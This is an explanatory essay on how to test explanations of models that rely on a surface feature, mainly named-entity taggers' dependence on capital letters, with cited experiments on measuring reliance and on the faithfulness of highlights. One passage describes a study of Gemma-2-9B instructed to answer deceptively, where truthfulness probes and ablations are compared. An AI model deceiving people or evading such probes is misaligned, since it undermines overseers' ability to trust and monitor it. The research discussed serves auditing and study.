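# How to judge explanations of a model that relies on one surface feature, and whether they hold where that feature is absent

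## A name tagger that depends on capital letters

Machine-learning models sometimes score highly because they rely on one surface feature of the input, a property of its form rather than its meaning, such as capital letters, a watermark or a fixed string of characters. People who build or audit such models use explanations of why a model gave its output, partly in the hope of noticing this reliance before it causes trouble. It is easiest to study how well explanations reveal the reliance when the feature is simple and easy to remove, like capital letters in English text. One line of code removes them, and people can still read the text.

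Name taggers rely heavily on capital letters. They perform named entity recognition, which means finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, place and organisation. Question-answering systems and software that blacks out personal data use the results.

A tagger's precision, P, is the share of the names it tagged that were right, and its recall, R, is the share of the true names that it found. The usual headline figure, F1, combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (Derczynski, Maynard and colleagues, 2014) tests the Stanford tagger, using a model trained on newswire, on ordinary news text and on the same text in lower case. On the ordinary text, precision was 89.2 and recall was 88.5, giving an F1 of about 88.8. In lower case, precision was 81.7 and recall was 4.1, giving an F1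 of 7.8, whereas a plain average would be 42.9. The tagger missed about 96 in every 100 names in the lower-case text because it labelled so few words, but most of the labels it did give were right.

### The 2019 experiment

Five years later Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, made the same comparison with a stronger, neural tagger and then tried to repair it. Their tagger was a recurrent network that processes a sentence in both directions, with a final layer that picks the most probable sequence of labels. Its inputs included ELMo embeddings, vectors for each word in its context, taken from a language model trained on normally capitalised text. They trained the tagger on CoNLL 2003, a standard collection of English news, and tested it on the collection's test set both as it stood and in lower case. F1 was 92.45 on the normal text and 34.46 on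 the lower-case text.

They did the same for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Accuracy fell from 97.85 to 88.66. The smaller drop is expected, since that task scores every word and capitals help mainly with proper nouns.

To repair the tagger, Mayhew and colleagues changed only the letter case of the training or test text, not the network. Two of their remedies used a truecaser, a second model that predicts which letters in lower-case text should be capitals.

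| Treatment of the text | F1, normal test text | F1, lower-case test text |
|---|---|---|
| Train on normal text | 92.45 | 34.46 |
| Lower-case everything, in training and at test | 89.32 | 89.32 |
| Train on normal text plus a lower-case copy | 91.67 | 89.31 |
| Train with a random half of the sentences in lower case | 91.68 | 89.05 |
| Train on normal text, truecase the test text | 82.93 | 82.93 |
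| Truecase both training and test text | 90.25 | 90.25 |

Training on both the cased and lower-cased versions gave the best average. Lower-casing half the sentences, without adding any text, did nearly as well, so the extra data does not explain the gain. Restoring capitals at test time, a common fix, did poorly. The truecaser, the model that restores them, scored 93.01 on Wikipedia but only 77.35 on the CoNLL test set, where headlines, bylines and sports tables follow different capitalisation conventions, which the tagger had learned.

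The third row matters most for what follows. The same network, with the same embeddings, reached 89.31 on lower-case text once its training included some. So the spelling of the words and the sentences around them hold nearly enough information to find the names. The first tagger ignored much of it, presumably because capitals had made it unnecessary during training. (Some of the collapse may come from ELMo itself, which had rarely met text without capitals, but the repaired tagger had the same handicap.)

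Mayhew and colleagues also tested their taggers on 3,580 tweets, scoring only whether a tagger found each name and ignoring its type. Training on both cased and lower-case text raised F1 from 58.63 to 66.14. Training on lower-case text alone lowered it to 53.13, so capitals still helped in tweets.

### Later results on letter case

Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019), in *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, found the same collapse in three kinds of tagger. On lower-case CoNLL text, scores fell from 89.2 to 57.8 for an older linear model, from 92.0 to 34.8 for an ELMo tagger, and from 90.8 to 0.4 for a recurrent network without ELMo. On lower-case Spanish, Dutch and German text, that network scored 1.0, 2.0 and 6.5. The German result is surprising because German capitalises every noun, which makes a capital much weaker evidence of a name. Text entirely in capitals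 also caused errors. The network missed the place name in "OHIO IS STUPID I HATE IT", although "Ohio" occurs fifteen times in its training data.

A tagger trained on normally capitalised text does not always fail when the capitals are removed. Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala (2021), in *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"*, trained one that scored 81.47 on the lower-case test, where the original scored 34.46. Their code followed the same published design as the network whose score Bodapati and colleagues reduced to 0.4. Kuster and colleagues had no firm explanation for the gap, though details such as whether the code ignores case when it looks up a word's vector could plausibly produce it. They confirmed that mixed training gives the best average on news, but they did not reproduce the gain on tweets, where their normally trained tagger scored 33.24 and the mixed ones slightly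 less. How far a tagger depends on capitals therefore has to be measured for each trained model, because neither the task nor the architecture determines it.

Older tools with this weakness are still in use. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) reports a trial of the name finder in NLTK, a popular Python toolkit, on aviation records typed wholly in capitals. The tool found some names in the capitalised text, all of which it labelled as organisations, but found none when the same records were in lower case.

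Many current systems instead prompt a large language model to copy out the sentence with a tag around each name. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, put up to 500 worked examples in the prompt and in nearly all cases matched or beat BERT, a smaller language model trained on the full dataset. Accuracy still drops on informal text. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) compares models small enough to run on a user's machine. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.753 on CoNLL news and 0.506 on noisy social-media text, and the specialised tagger GLiNER-large scored 0.739 and 0.599. But social-media text differs from news in its vocabulary and unfamiliar names as well as its capitals, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of letter case.

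The same problem affects *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026), which tested detectors of personal data on run-on sentences, shorthand and typing errors. The spaCy tagger's recall fell from 0.725 to 0.457 for places, but only from 0.967 to 0.951 for people. Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest that distinctive capitals helped with people's names. They may be right, but at least one of their messy examples keeps the capitals on "William Stevenson", and examples like that can't show how well the tagger finds names without capitals.

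*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled test. It makes small edits to test sentences, including changes to letter case, and checks whether models from BERT to GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 still answer correctly. Large language models were more robust than older models, and greater size helped with surface-level edits but not with deeper ones. For name tagging, the most revealing edit was swapping in names from regions that training data tends to neglect, not changing letter case.

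Capitals still affect how language models process text internally. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, studied thirteen fairly small models, nine for text and four for text with images. They changed only the letter case of each question and measured attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of the input as it computes its internal representation of the others. In their main test model, capitalizing the span with the correct answer raised that span's share of attention by about two percentage points, while putting the whole input into lower case changed it by less than 0.4 points. With the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark rose from 29.59% to 44.39%. Because the experimenters had picked out the correct answer themselves, that gain is best read as measuring how readily capitals can steer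 the model. Alternating case ("tArGeT") drew even more attention but lowered accuracy, by nearly 14 points at worst, so more attention to a span does not necessarily mean that it helped. In the two text models that reason at length before answering, accuracy typically changed by less than half a point.

A drop from 92 to 34 therefore seems specific to certain taggers, mostly from the 2010s. Newer language models depend on capitals less and in a different way, using them as a general sign of importance. The old tagger is still better for testing explanations because it depends heavily on capitals and the cause is known.

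### When a capital letter is a spurious cue

There is nothing foolish about using capitals. Derczynski and colleagues counted letter case in the *Wall Street Journal* part of a standard news collection and found that 68.5% of all words were in lower case, against 1.1% of named entities. If the second figure holds word by word, Bayes' rule gives

P(name | lower case) / P(name) = P(lower case | name) / P(lower case) = 0.011 / 0.685 ≈ 0.016.

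A lower-case word in that newspaper is about one sixtieth as likely to belong to a name as a word picked at random. Capitals also show whether "little rock" is a city in Arkansas or a small stone, which spelling alone cannot. Taggers that ignore case do worse on edited text. The recurrent network of Bodapati and colleagues lost about five points on English news and nearly ten on Dutch when they made it ignore case, and that version missed the name of the water park in "come with me to Raging Waters".

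In three collections of tweets, the same ratio is 0.10, 0.19 and 0.24. Lower case is therefore much weaker evidence against a name in tweets than in newspapers, and a tagger that gives it the weight appropriate for newspapers will miss names in tweets.

Other inputs have no capitals at all. Speech recognisers commonly output lower-case words without punctuation, and *Fotheidil* (2025), which describes a transcription system for Irish, adds a second model to restore both capitals and punctuation. *MultiCoNER* (2022), a multilingual collection for name tagging, notes that search queries and voice commands also lack capitals. *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023), a public competition, lower-cased its sentences so that entrants' models could not exploit surface form.

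A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so on inputs the model is meant to handle. Capitals are a legitimate cue for a tagger that will only process edited news, but they are spurious when someone uses the same tagger, with the same weights, on the output of a speech recogniser. An explanation can show that a tagger uses capitals, but we can't judge whether that is a fault without knowing the intended inputs.

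### A toy tagger and five kinds of explanation

Nobody can write out the formula of a real neural tagger in a form a person could follow, so it helps to have an invented one with nothing hidden. The toy tagger gives each word a score

s = −3 + 6C + 2K + 2X,

where C is 1 if the word has a capital, K is 1 if it is on a list of known names, X is 1 if the context suggests a name, and each is 0 otherwise. It turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), and tags the word as a name when the probability is above 0.5, which happens exactly when s is above zero.

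| Other cues present | With a capital | In lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither K nor X | s = 3, probability 0.953, tagged | s = −3, probability 0.047, not tagged |
| One of the two | s = 5, probability 0.993, tagged | s = −1, probability 0.269, not tagged |
| Both | s = 7, probability 0.999, tagged | s = 1, probability 0.731, tagged |

The other cues affect the tagger's decision only when a word has no capital. They then determine it entirely, and the tagger needs both. The second column of results shows the tagger's fallback behaviour, meaning what a model does and which cues it uses when the feature it normally relies on is absent.

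Suppose the toy tagger is given the photo caption "Paris again". "Paris" has a capital and is on the list, and the context provides no evidence either way, so the tagger gives it a 0.993 probability of being a name. An explanation of this result could take several forms.

An attribution scores the importance of each part of the input. If the parts are the words of the caption, "Paris" might score 0.9 and "again" 0. Word scores cannot separate the effect of the capital P from that of the city's spelling, because both are in the same word. To separate them, an attribution can score the three cues instead, giving 6 to the capital, 2 to the known name and 0 to the context.

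An if-then rule gives a condition that is enough for the output. For the toy tagger, the rule would be "if a word starts with a capital letter, tag it as a name", which has no exceptions.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the output, for instance that "Paris" would not be tagged if it were written "paris". This holds for the caption, where the probability drops to 0.269, but not for "she flew to paris", where the context suggests a name and the probability is 0.731.

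An explanation can also be a plain-language sentence, like one a language model writes when a user asks for its reasons: "This is a name because Paris is the capital of France." Most readers would accept it. The toy tagger does consult its list of names, but it would have tagged the capitalized word as a name even without the list, with a score of 0.953.

The last kind is a reading of the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A researcher might find a pattern among them that is strong for "Paris" and weak for "paris", suppress it, and see whether the tag disappears. In the toy tagger, the term 6C corresponds to that pattern.

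All five explanations could accompany the same correct tag, and an auditor would have to check each for three properties. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what the model uses. It is useful if a person who has it finds the dependence, or predicts the model, better than a person who does not. It transfers if it stays accurate on inputs where the feature is missing. The rule about capitals is perfectly accurate for the toy tagger, but it never applies in a lower-case transcript, while the tagger still tags some words and not others.

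## Measuring how far a model relies on the feature

To check an explanation that attributes a tagger's output to capital letters, we need separate evidence of how much the capitals mattered. We can get this from the formula for the toy tagger, but for a real network we need experiments, and experiments that look alike can measure quite different things.

### Correlated, encoded or used

A model relies on a surface feature when its output depends on that feature. People who suspect a model of this often fail to distinguish it from two other claims, that the feature correlates with the label in the data and that the model's activations encode the feature.

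In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, each pair has a label for whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "never" as when it doesn't. This correlation is a property of the data, and a model trained on MNLI may or may not rely on it.

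To find out what a model encodes, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. But in the synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property with high accuracy even though the model didn't need it for its task. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces this problem to the fact that the probe is trained after the model, with no connection to the model's own predictions. If the toy tagger's program also stored the length of each word, a probe could read the length perfectly, but changing it would not alter any tags, because the tagger's formula has no term for length.

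In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show the same gap in a real language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of components and ranked them by their weight in a truthfulness probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only twelve components were in the top hundred of both lists. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only on the probe list flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference between the first two groups was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the components on one half of the data and tested on the other. Even so, a component's weight in the probe was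 a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

Reliance is how much the model's output changes when the feature alone is changed. If x is an input with the feature, x′ is the same input without it, and p is the probability that the model gives to the label, then

R = average of p(x) − p(x′).

For the toy tagger, removing the capital lowers the probability by about 0.91 if the word has no other cue in its favour, 0.72 if it has one, and 0.27 if it has both, but the score s falls by 6 in every case. Any figure for the model's reliance therefore depends on the scale and on the mix of inputs that the experimenter averages over, and means little unless both are given.

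### Where feature and label disagree

An auditor can learn a lot before editing anything by sorting existing test examples into four cells. For example, one imaginary tagger might use only capitals, while another uses only spelling and context and never makes a mistake.

| | The word is a name | The word is not a name |
|---|---|---|
| Has a capital | "Paris": both tag it | "Yesterday", opening a sentence: only the capitals tagger tags it |
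| In lower case | "paris", in a transcript: only the spelling-and-context tagger tags it | "again": neither tags it |

The taggers behave identically in the two cells where the feature and the label agree, so data from those cells can't distinguish them. If 970 of 1,000 test words fall in those cells, the capitals tagger scores 97%. Only the other 30 words, where the feature and the label disagree, provide evidence about which cue a tagger uses. Among words of this kind, the toy tagger gets "Yesterday" wrong, and it also misses "paris" unless the context helps.

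Even on unusual data, a high rate of one answer when a feature is present is not enough to show that a model relies on that feature. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, counted how often a model gave a particular label when a trigger word appeared in data from outside its training set. A sentiment classifier answered "negative" for 97.5% of product reviews containing "worst". But most reviews containing "worst" are negative, and the measure has no matching rate for reviews without the word. Haraguchi and colleagues also required the model to perform worse on inputs with the trigger than on the outside data overall. They acknowledge that they had no way to validate the shortcuts they found.

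### UNMASK: comparing rates, then editing the text

Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI. They applied their method to both, making the missing comparison and then adding an edit.

First, a larger model, GPT-4o, reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns as short programs, such as one that checks the hypothesis against a list of negation words. This gave 625 candidates. After discarding faulty and duplicate programs, Ravuru and Srivastava kept ten patterns whose correlation with a label also appeared in held-out data.

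Next they looked at one of the disagreeing cells, the examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. They asked whether the model gives the usual label there more often than it does when the pattern is absent. The test is a one-sided two-proportion z-test, one-sided because only a raised rate counts as evidence of reliance. With rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ examples, and p the rate in both groups together,

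z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Suppose a tagger wrongly tags 60 of 200 capitalised words that are not names, and 40 of 800 lower-case ones. The error rates are 0.30 and 0.05, the overall rate is 0.10, and z is 0.25/0.0237, or about 10.5. This is above 2.33, the threshold for the 1% level that Ravuru and Srivastava used.

All ten patterns passed on both models, so the test filtered out none of them at this stage. A raised rate can have causes other than the feature itself. Hypotheses containing "never" may differ from the rest in length, topic or difficulty, and the model may be reacting to those differences.

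The last step therefore changes the text itself. GPT-4o edits each example as little as it can to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label is still correct. Each edited example is then compared only with its original, so that differences between sentences don't affect the result. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the probability of its label by more than three points on average and the drop was significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test.

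By that criterion, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The results were the same across three training runs. Four of the ten patterns show how the criterion led to these results.

| Pattern | Odds ratio in the data | Average fall in the label's probability, in points | Edited pairs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words (entailment) | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Both models use it |
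| Negation word in the hypothesis (contradiction) | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Both models use it |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis (contradiction) | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | Only BERT uses it |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis (contradiction) | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither uses it |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not lead a model to use it. That principle is right, but the row is weak evidence for it. The fall of 7.4 points is larger than the 6.8 that passed in the row above. Dividing the t-statistic by the square root of the number of pairs gives a standardised effect on BERT of 0.32 for the rejected pattern and 0.28 for negation words, which passed easily. The rejected pattern was tested on only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation words. Ravuru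 and Srivastava estimate that 27 pairs give about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size, though they still favour the view that the models don't use the pattern. RoBERTa's result for the pattern in the third row is better evidence, since its t-statistic was only −0.11 over 78 pairs.

They also ran the method on film reviews, where it found that BERT used none of the thirteen word lists they could test, such as "superb, excellent, wonderful". They had expected this, since sentiment words are what the task is about. The edit has to keep a positive review positive, so presumably another word of praise replaces "superb" and the prediction doesn't change. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words when a synonym or the rest of the review conveys the same sentiment, but it would be odd to conclude that BERT ignores sentiment words.

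Edits of this kind are imperfect. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, a human reviewer found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. Some of the failures were slight, such as "never" becoming "rarely". When an example contains several patterns, the editor removes them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. This matters most in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on online comments, where removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, but the edits often removed other group names too.

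Letter case is much easier, because nobody has to trust a language model to make the edit.

### When feature and label never disagree in training

Sometimes the training data contain no examples where the two cues disagree. If every name is capitalized and nothing else is, the data don't favor either spelling or capitals as the cue for names. A model trained on them must still produce an output when the two conflict.

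Experiments from August 2026 deliberately created this situation in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. One experiment trained a classifier to separate code with Spanish wording from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The classifier sorted the test texts by language, not by whether they were code. The experimenters repeated this with pairs drawn from 37 features, including text entirely in capitals, a random string planted once in a passage, formal style, sycophancy and lying. There were 663 workable pairs, and each could be combined in two ways, giving 1,326 comparisons. For example, one classifier had to separate confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones, and another had to separate confident, sad texts from hesitant, happy ones.

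They trained classifiers in two ways. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of the model itself, while a probe leaves the model alone and learns only from its activations. For each contest they measured how strongly the classifier followed feature A over feature B on the two kinds of text it had not seen, as an average log-odds D. One number per feature turned out to be nearly enough to account for the results:

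D ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the expected result. To test the idea, the experimenters fitted the strengths to every pair but one and predicted the winner of the pair they had left out. They were right for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

The strengths measured with a probe and under fine-tuning agree only in part, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order. For a probe, a feature's strength is roughly how far it shifts the average activations, and text in all capitals fits that pattern closely. The relationship is much looser under fine-tuning, where classifiers use planted strings more often than the strings' small effect on the activations would suggest. So even among features that a model plainly encodes, how prominently it encodes them only roughly predicts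 which one a fine-tuned classifier will use.

The experimenters then filled one of the empty cells. For example, they added English code to the training set, labelled as code, and kept Spanish prose for the test. This shifted nearly every pair by 10 to 20 units of log-odds (10 units multiply the odds by about 22,000) towards the weaker feature, which was the one they wanted the classifier to learn. The classifier then got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. The method failed systematically where the stronger feature led by more than about 12.7 units, and it barely helped against "leetspeak", which swaps letters for digits throughout a text. The mixed-case training that fixed the 2019 name tagger worked similarly, by supplying names without capitals.

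The exact figures may be unreliable because AI systems carried out most of the work and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The write-up gives its overall account about an 80% chance of being correct, and better-than-even odds that at least one conclusion is wrong. Its main stated concern is the way language models generated the texts. The single strength number also has known exceptions. When confidence and mood compete under fine-tuning, reversing the pairing changes which one wins. When two features are nearly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produce a classifier that gives the same answer to almost every input.

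When two cues conflict, the test shows which one prevails, which Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) call cue preference in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. A model can still rely on the other cue. In the toy tagger, capitals outweigh the list of known names in both cells where the two disagree and the context gives no help, but being on the list still adds 2 to the score. An explanation that left out the list because capitals outweigh it would be incomplete.

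### Reliance or unfamiliar input?

A serious objection to measuring reliance by removing the feature is that the fall in score may overstate the reliance. Lower-casing the input to a tagger trained on edited news removes a cue, but it also produces text unlike almost all of the training data. As with deleting words, the unfamiliar text alone might cause errors. Lower-casing can even change how a language model splits a word into pieces before processing it.

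Research on image classifiers shows how much can turn on this. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) proposed measuring reliance by suppressing one kind of visual information at a time and recording the loss of accuracy. On that measure, convolutional networks (a standard type of image classifier) appeared to rely more on shape than on texture. Jiang and colleagues objected that a larger loss may mean stronger reliance, a more destructive edit, or both. They estimated the damage from each edit separately, without using the networks under test. From simple hand-designed image features they computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and defined the damage as

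1 − J(edited images) / J(original images).

Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with warping, which suppresses shape, at equal damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blurring, reversing the earlier conclusion. Matching for damage may not fully explain the reversal, because they also replaced the earlier method of disrupting shape, which shuffled patches of the image. Even without matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy to blurring than to warping at one representative setting.

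Lower-casing text removes little of the information a name tagger needs, because the retrained network of Mayhew and colleagues did almost as well on lower-case text. Nearly all of the original tagger's 58-point drop must therefore come from its reliance on capitals, its unfamiliarity with lower-case text, or both.

The pattern of errors hints at how far a model relies on capitals. On lower-case news, the older Stanford tagger mostly stopped tagging words as names, as it would if it relied on capitals. But unfamiliar text might also make a tagger default to "not a name", by far the most common label. The network that missed "Ohio" in an all-capitals tweet can't have been treating every capital as a sign of a name. Either it relied on a narrower cue, perhaps a capital followed by lower-case letters, or the unusual text caused the error in some other way.

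A better way to separate the effects is to make two edits that are equally strange, only one of which turns the cue against the right answer. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build this into their definition for models that answer questions about images:

reliance = error rate after the misleading edit − error rate after the control edit.

To measure reliance on the surrounding scene, an object is erased from a photograph, the things that usually accompany it are left in place, and the model is asked whether the object is there. For the control, the model is shown the same edited photograph and asked about an absent object unrelated to the scene. The control error rate is then subtracted from the first. Any trouble the model has with edited photographs affects both rates, so most of it cancels. For reliance on writing in the image, the misleading edit adds a sentence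 saying that a visible object is absent, and the control edit adds one saying that it is present. In a further check on two of the models, placebo edits changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses related controls for interventions inside image classifiers. One is a sham edit that follows the full procedure but leaves the cue unchanged. Others alter a neighbouring or random region of the same size as the one containing the cue.

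The same idea would work for a name tagger. The experimenter would put the names in lower case in one copy of a sentence, and the same number of other capitalised words, such as the first word, in lower case in another. If the tagger misses the names only in the first copy, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation. The experimenter could also capitalise ordinary words. A tagger that relies on capitals should then tag those words as names, a specific mistake that general confusion would not predict.

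Dillitzer and colleagues made such a comparison with language models. Putting the correct answer in capitals and everything else in lower case raised their main test model's accuracy by 1.85 points. The reverse, with the answer in lower case and the rest in capitals, is among a group of edits that systematically lowered accuracy in models that don't reason at length first. Both versions look odd, so oddness alone can't explain why one helps and the other hurts. The pattern also held across three families of tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, so it is unlikely to be an accident of how the text was split.

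The most direct way to answer the objection is to test whether reliance measured on edited inputs predicts failures on unedited ones. Mohammad and Younis also ran this test. Across 18 models, reliance on the scene had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often each model reported absent objects in unedited photographs. Reliance on pasted words predicted which models would be misled by real handwritten stickers, with a correlation of 0.76 over 30 models and 0.93 over the nine not used to design the measure. It was a weaker predictor on a collection of web images chosen to provoke such errors, where a model's general tendency to answer "yes" predicted them better.

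## What a faithful explanation of such a model has to say

An auditor who has measured how much a tagger relies on capital letters can use that measurement to check explanations of the tagger. The check only works if an explanation specifies what the model uses, and the most common kind, a highlighted word, often doesn't.

### Faithful, plausible and true

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

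"It tagged Paris because Paris is a city" is a poor explanation of the toy tagger's output, even though Paris is a city and most readers would accept the explanation. The tagger's formula contains nothing about cities, and the capital letter added most to the score. "It tagged Paris because of the capital P" is much closer to the calculation, although it describes a poor rule that also tags "Yesterday" at the start of a sentence.

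*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme cases to show how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could understand it. If we instead asked people which words they would use to make the decision, and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with how the model works.

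Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement. People can't tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well, they wouldn't need one. A test also shouldn't score an explanation higher for matching the words that human annotators marked as important, because annotators would mark "Paris" in "Paris again" whatever the tagger had used. Lyu and colleagues point out that an odd-looking explanation may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the model really does rely on something odd. Someone who dismisses "because of the capital P" as silly hasn't checked whether the model relies on the capital letter.

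An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it reached its answers.

Lyu and colleagues found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers mostly define it by whichever test they run, such as removing the words an explanation highlights. Some tests assume that two models with the same outputs must reason in the same way, so a faithful method has to explain them identically. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption because different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list by different steps. Similarly, a name tagger that uses capitals and one that uses spelling can agree on nearly every word of a newspaper.

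Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful it is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of the possible inputs. The region matters a great deal for a tagger that depends on capitals.

### What a highlighted word leaves open

The main difficulty with highlights can be set out as a short argument:

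1. A word score measures how much a word contributed to the output.
2. Capitalisation is a property of a word, and not a separate word with a score of its own.
3. So whatever the capital contributes goes into the score of the word that has it, together with whatever the spelling contributes.
4. A high score on "Paris" therefore fits a model that relies on the capital, on the name, or on both.

We can invent two more taggers, one that uses only capitals, with the score s = −3 + 8C, and one that uses only the list of known names, with s = −3 + 8K. To get a word score for "Paris" in the caption "Paris again", we can blank the word out, which sets C and K to zero, and record how far s falls.

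| Tagger | s for "Paris" | s with the word blanked out | Word score | s for "paris" | s for "Yesterday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy tagger | 5 | −3 | 8 | −1 | 3 |
| Capitals only | 5 | −3 | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| List only | 5 | −3 | 8 | 5 | −3 |

The explanation highlights "Paris" for all three taggers, which is accurate because "Paris" accounted for the whole rise in the score. But the taggers treat "paris" and "Yesterday" differently, and those are the words an auditor would worry about.

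Researchers who explain image classifiers call this the gap between "where" and "what". *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three faces whose age a model had estimated. The highlighted region was the area around the eyes in all three. A more detailed analysis suggests that the model classified one face as a young child's because of its large irises and another as over sixty because of its wrinkles. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives this gap as a reason to look beyond attribution, since people have to guess which feature in the highlighted region mattered.

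A highlight can mislead even when the model provably received only the highlighted words. In some systems, one component selects words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers have usually counted such highlights as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the selection could still encode the answer in a form no reader would notice, such as the number of capital letters. They tried to predict three systems' decisions from simple counts of punctuation, capitals and length. On a collection of news articles, counts from the highlighted words gave scores of 43.3 to 47.7, compared with 41.4 for the same counts from the full text. The form of the highlighted text therefore contained information about the decision that a reader thinking about the words' meaning would miss.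 Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the systems used such signals, and the experiment doesn't separate capitals from commas. They conclude that an explanation must be accurate about causes and also work the way its readers will assume it does.

### Text in capitals and case-sensitive tokens

When a text is entirely in capitals, highlighting words may not show where the feature is. Suppose a spam filter gives each message the score −3 + 6U, where U is the share of its words in capitals. A ten-word message entirely in capitals scores 3. If we delete one word, the other nine are still in capitals, so U is still 1 and the score does not change. A highlight that scores each word by the effect of deleting it therefore gives every word 0, although the output depends only on capitals.

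Other scoring methods, such as Shapley values, do better on the total. A part's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. If an empty message counts as having no capitals, each of the ten words gets 0.6, and the scores add up to the correct 6. But the highlighting would be the same if the filter had reacted to the message being in Spanish, or to any other property that all ten words share. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study of highlights on images, suggests that highlights may also lead people to concentrate on the marked features and give too little weight to important unmarked attributes.

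Part of the effect of capitals also seems to depend on the contrast between the answer and its surroundings, which is not a property of any single word. In the main test model of Dillitzer and colleagues, capitalising everything raised attention to the answer by only 1.16 points, little more than half the effect of capitalising the answer alone. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that scores for individual tokens, the pieces into which a model splits its text, cannot capture interactions between them.

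Even when a tokenizer gives each capitalised form its own entry, a token's score can't show whether the model relies on the capital or the word. RoBERTa's vocabulary has separate entries for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG". According to *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025), the model treats these as completely distinct before training, each with its own vector. If "Paris" and "paris" are distinct in the same way, a score on "Paris" applies only to the capitalised form. But that token still combines the name with the capital, and there is no smaller piece to score. The highlight would be the same whether the model had learned something that capitalised tokens have in common or something about this one city.

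The second premise, that a capital is not a separate item, holds for vocabularies like RoBERTa's, but it depends on the tokenizer. If a tokenizer wrote each capital as a separate marker in front of a lower-case word, the capital would have its own position in the input and its own score.

### Scoring the capital by itself

Scoring properties instead of words, as with the toy tagger's three cues, removes the ambiguity, but someone must first think to include capitalisation as a property.

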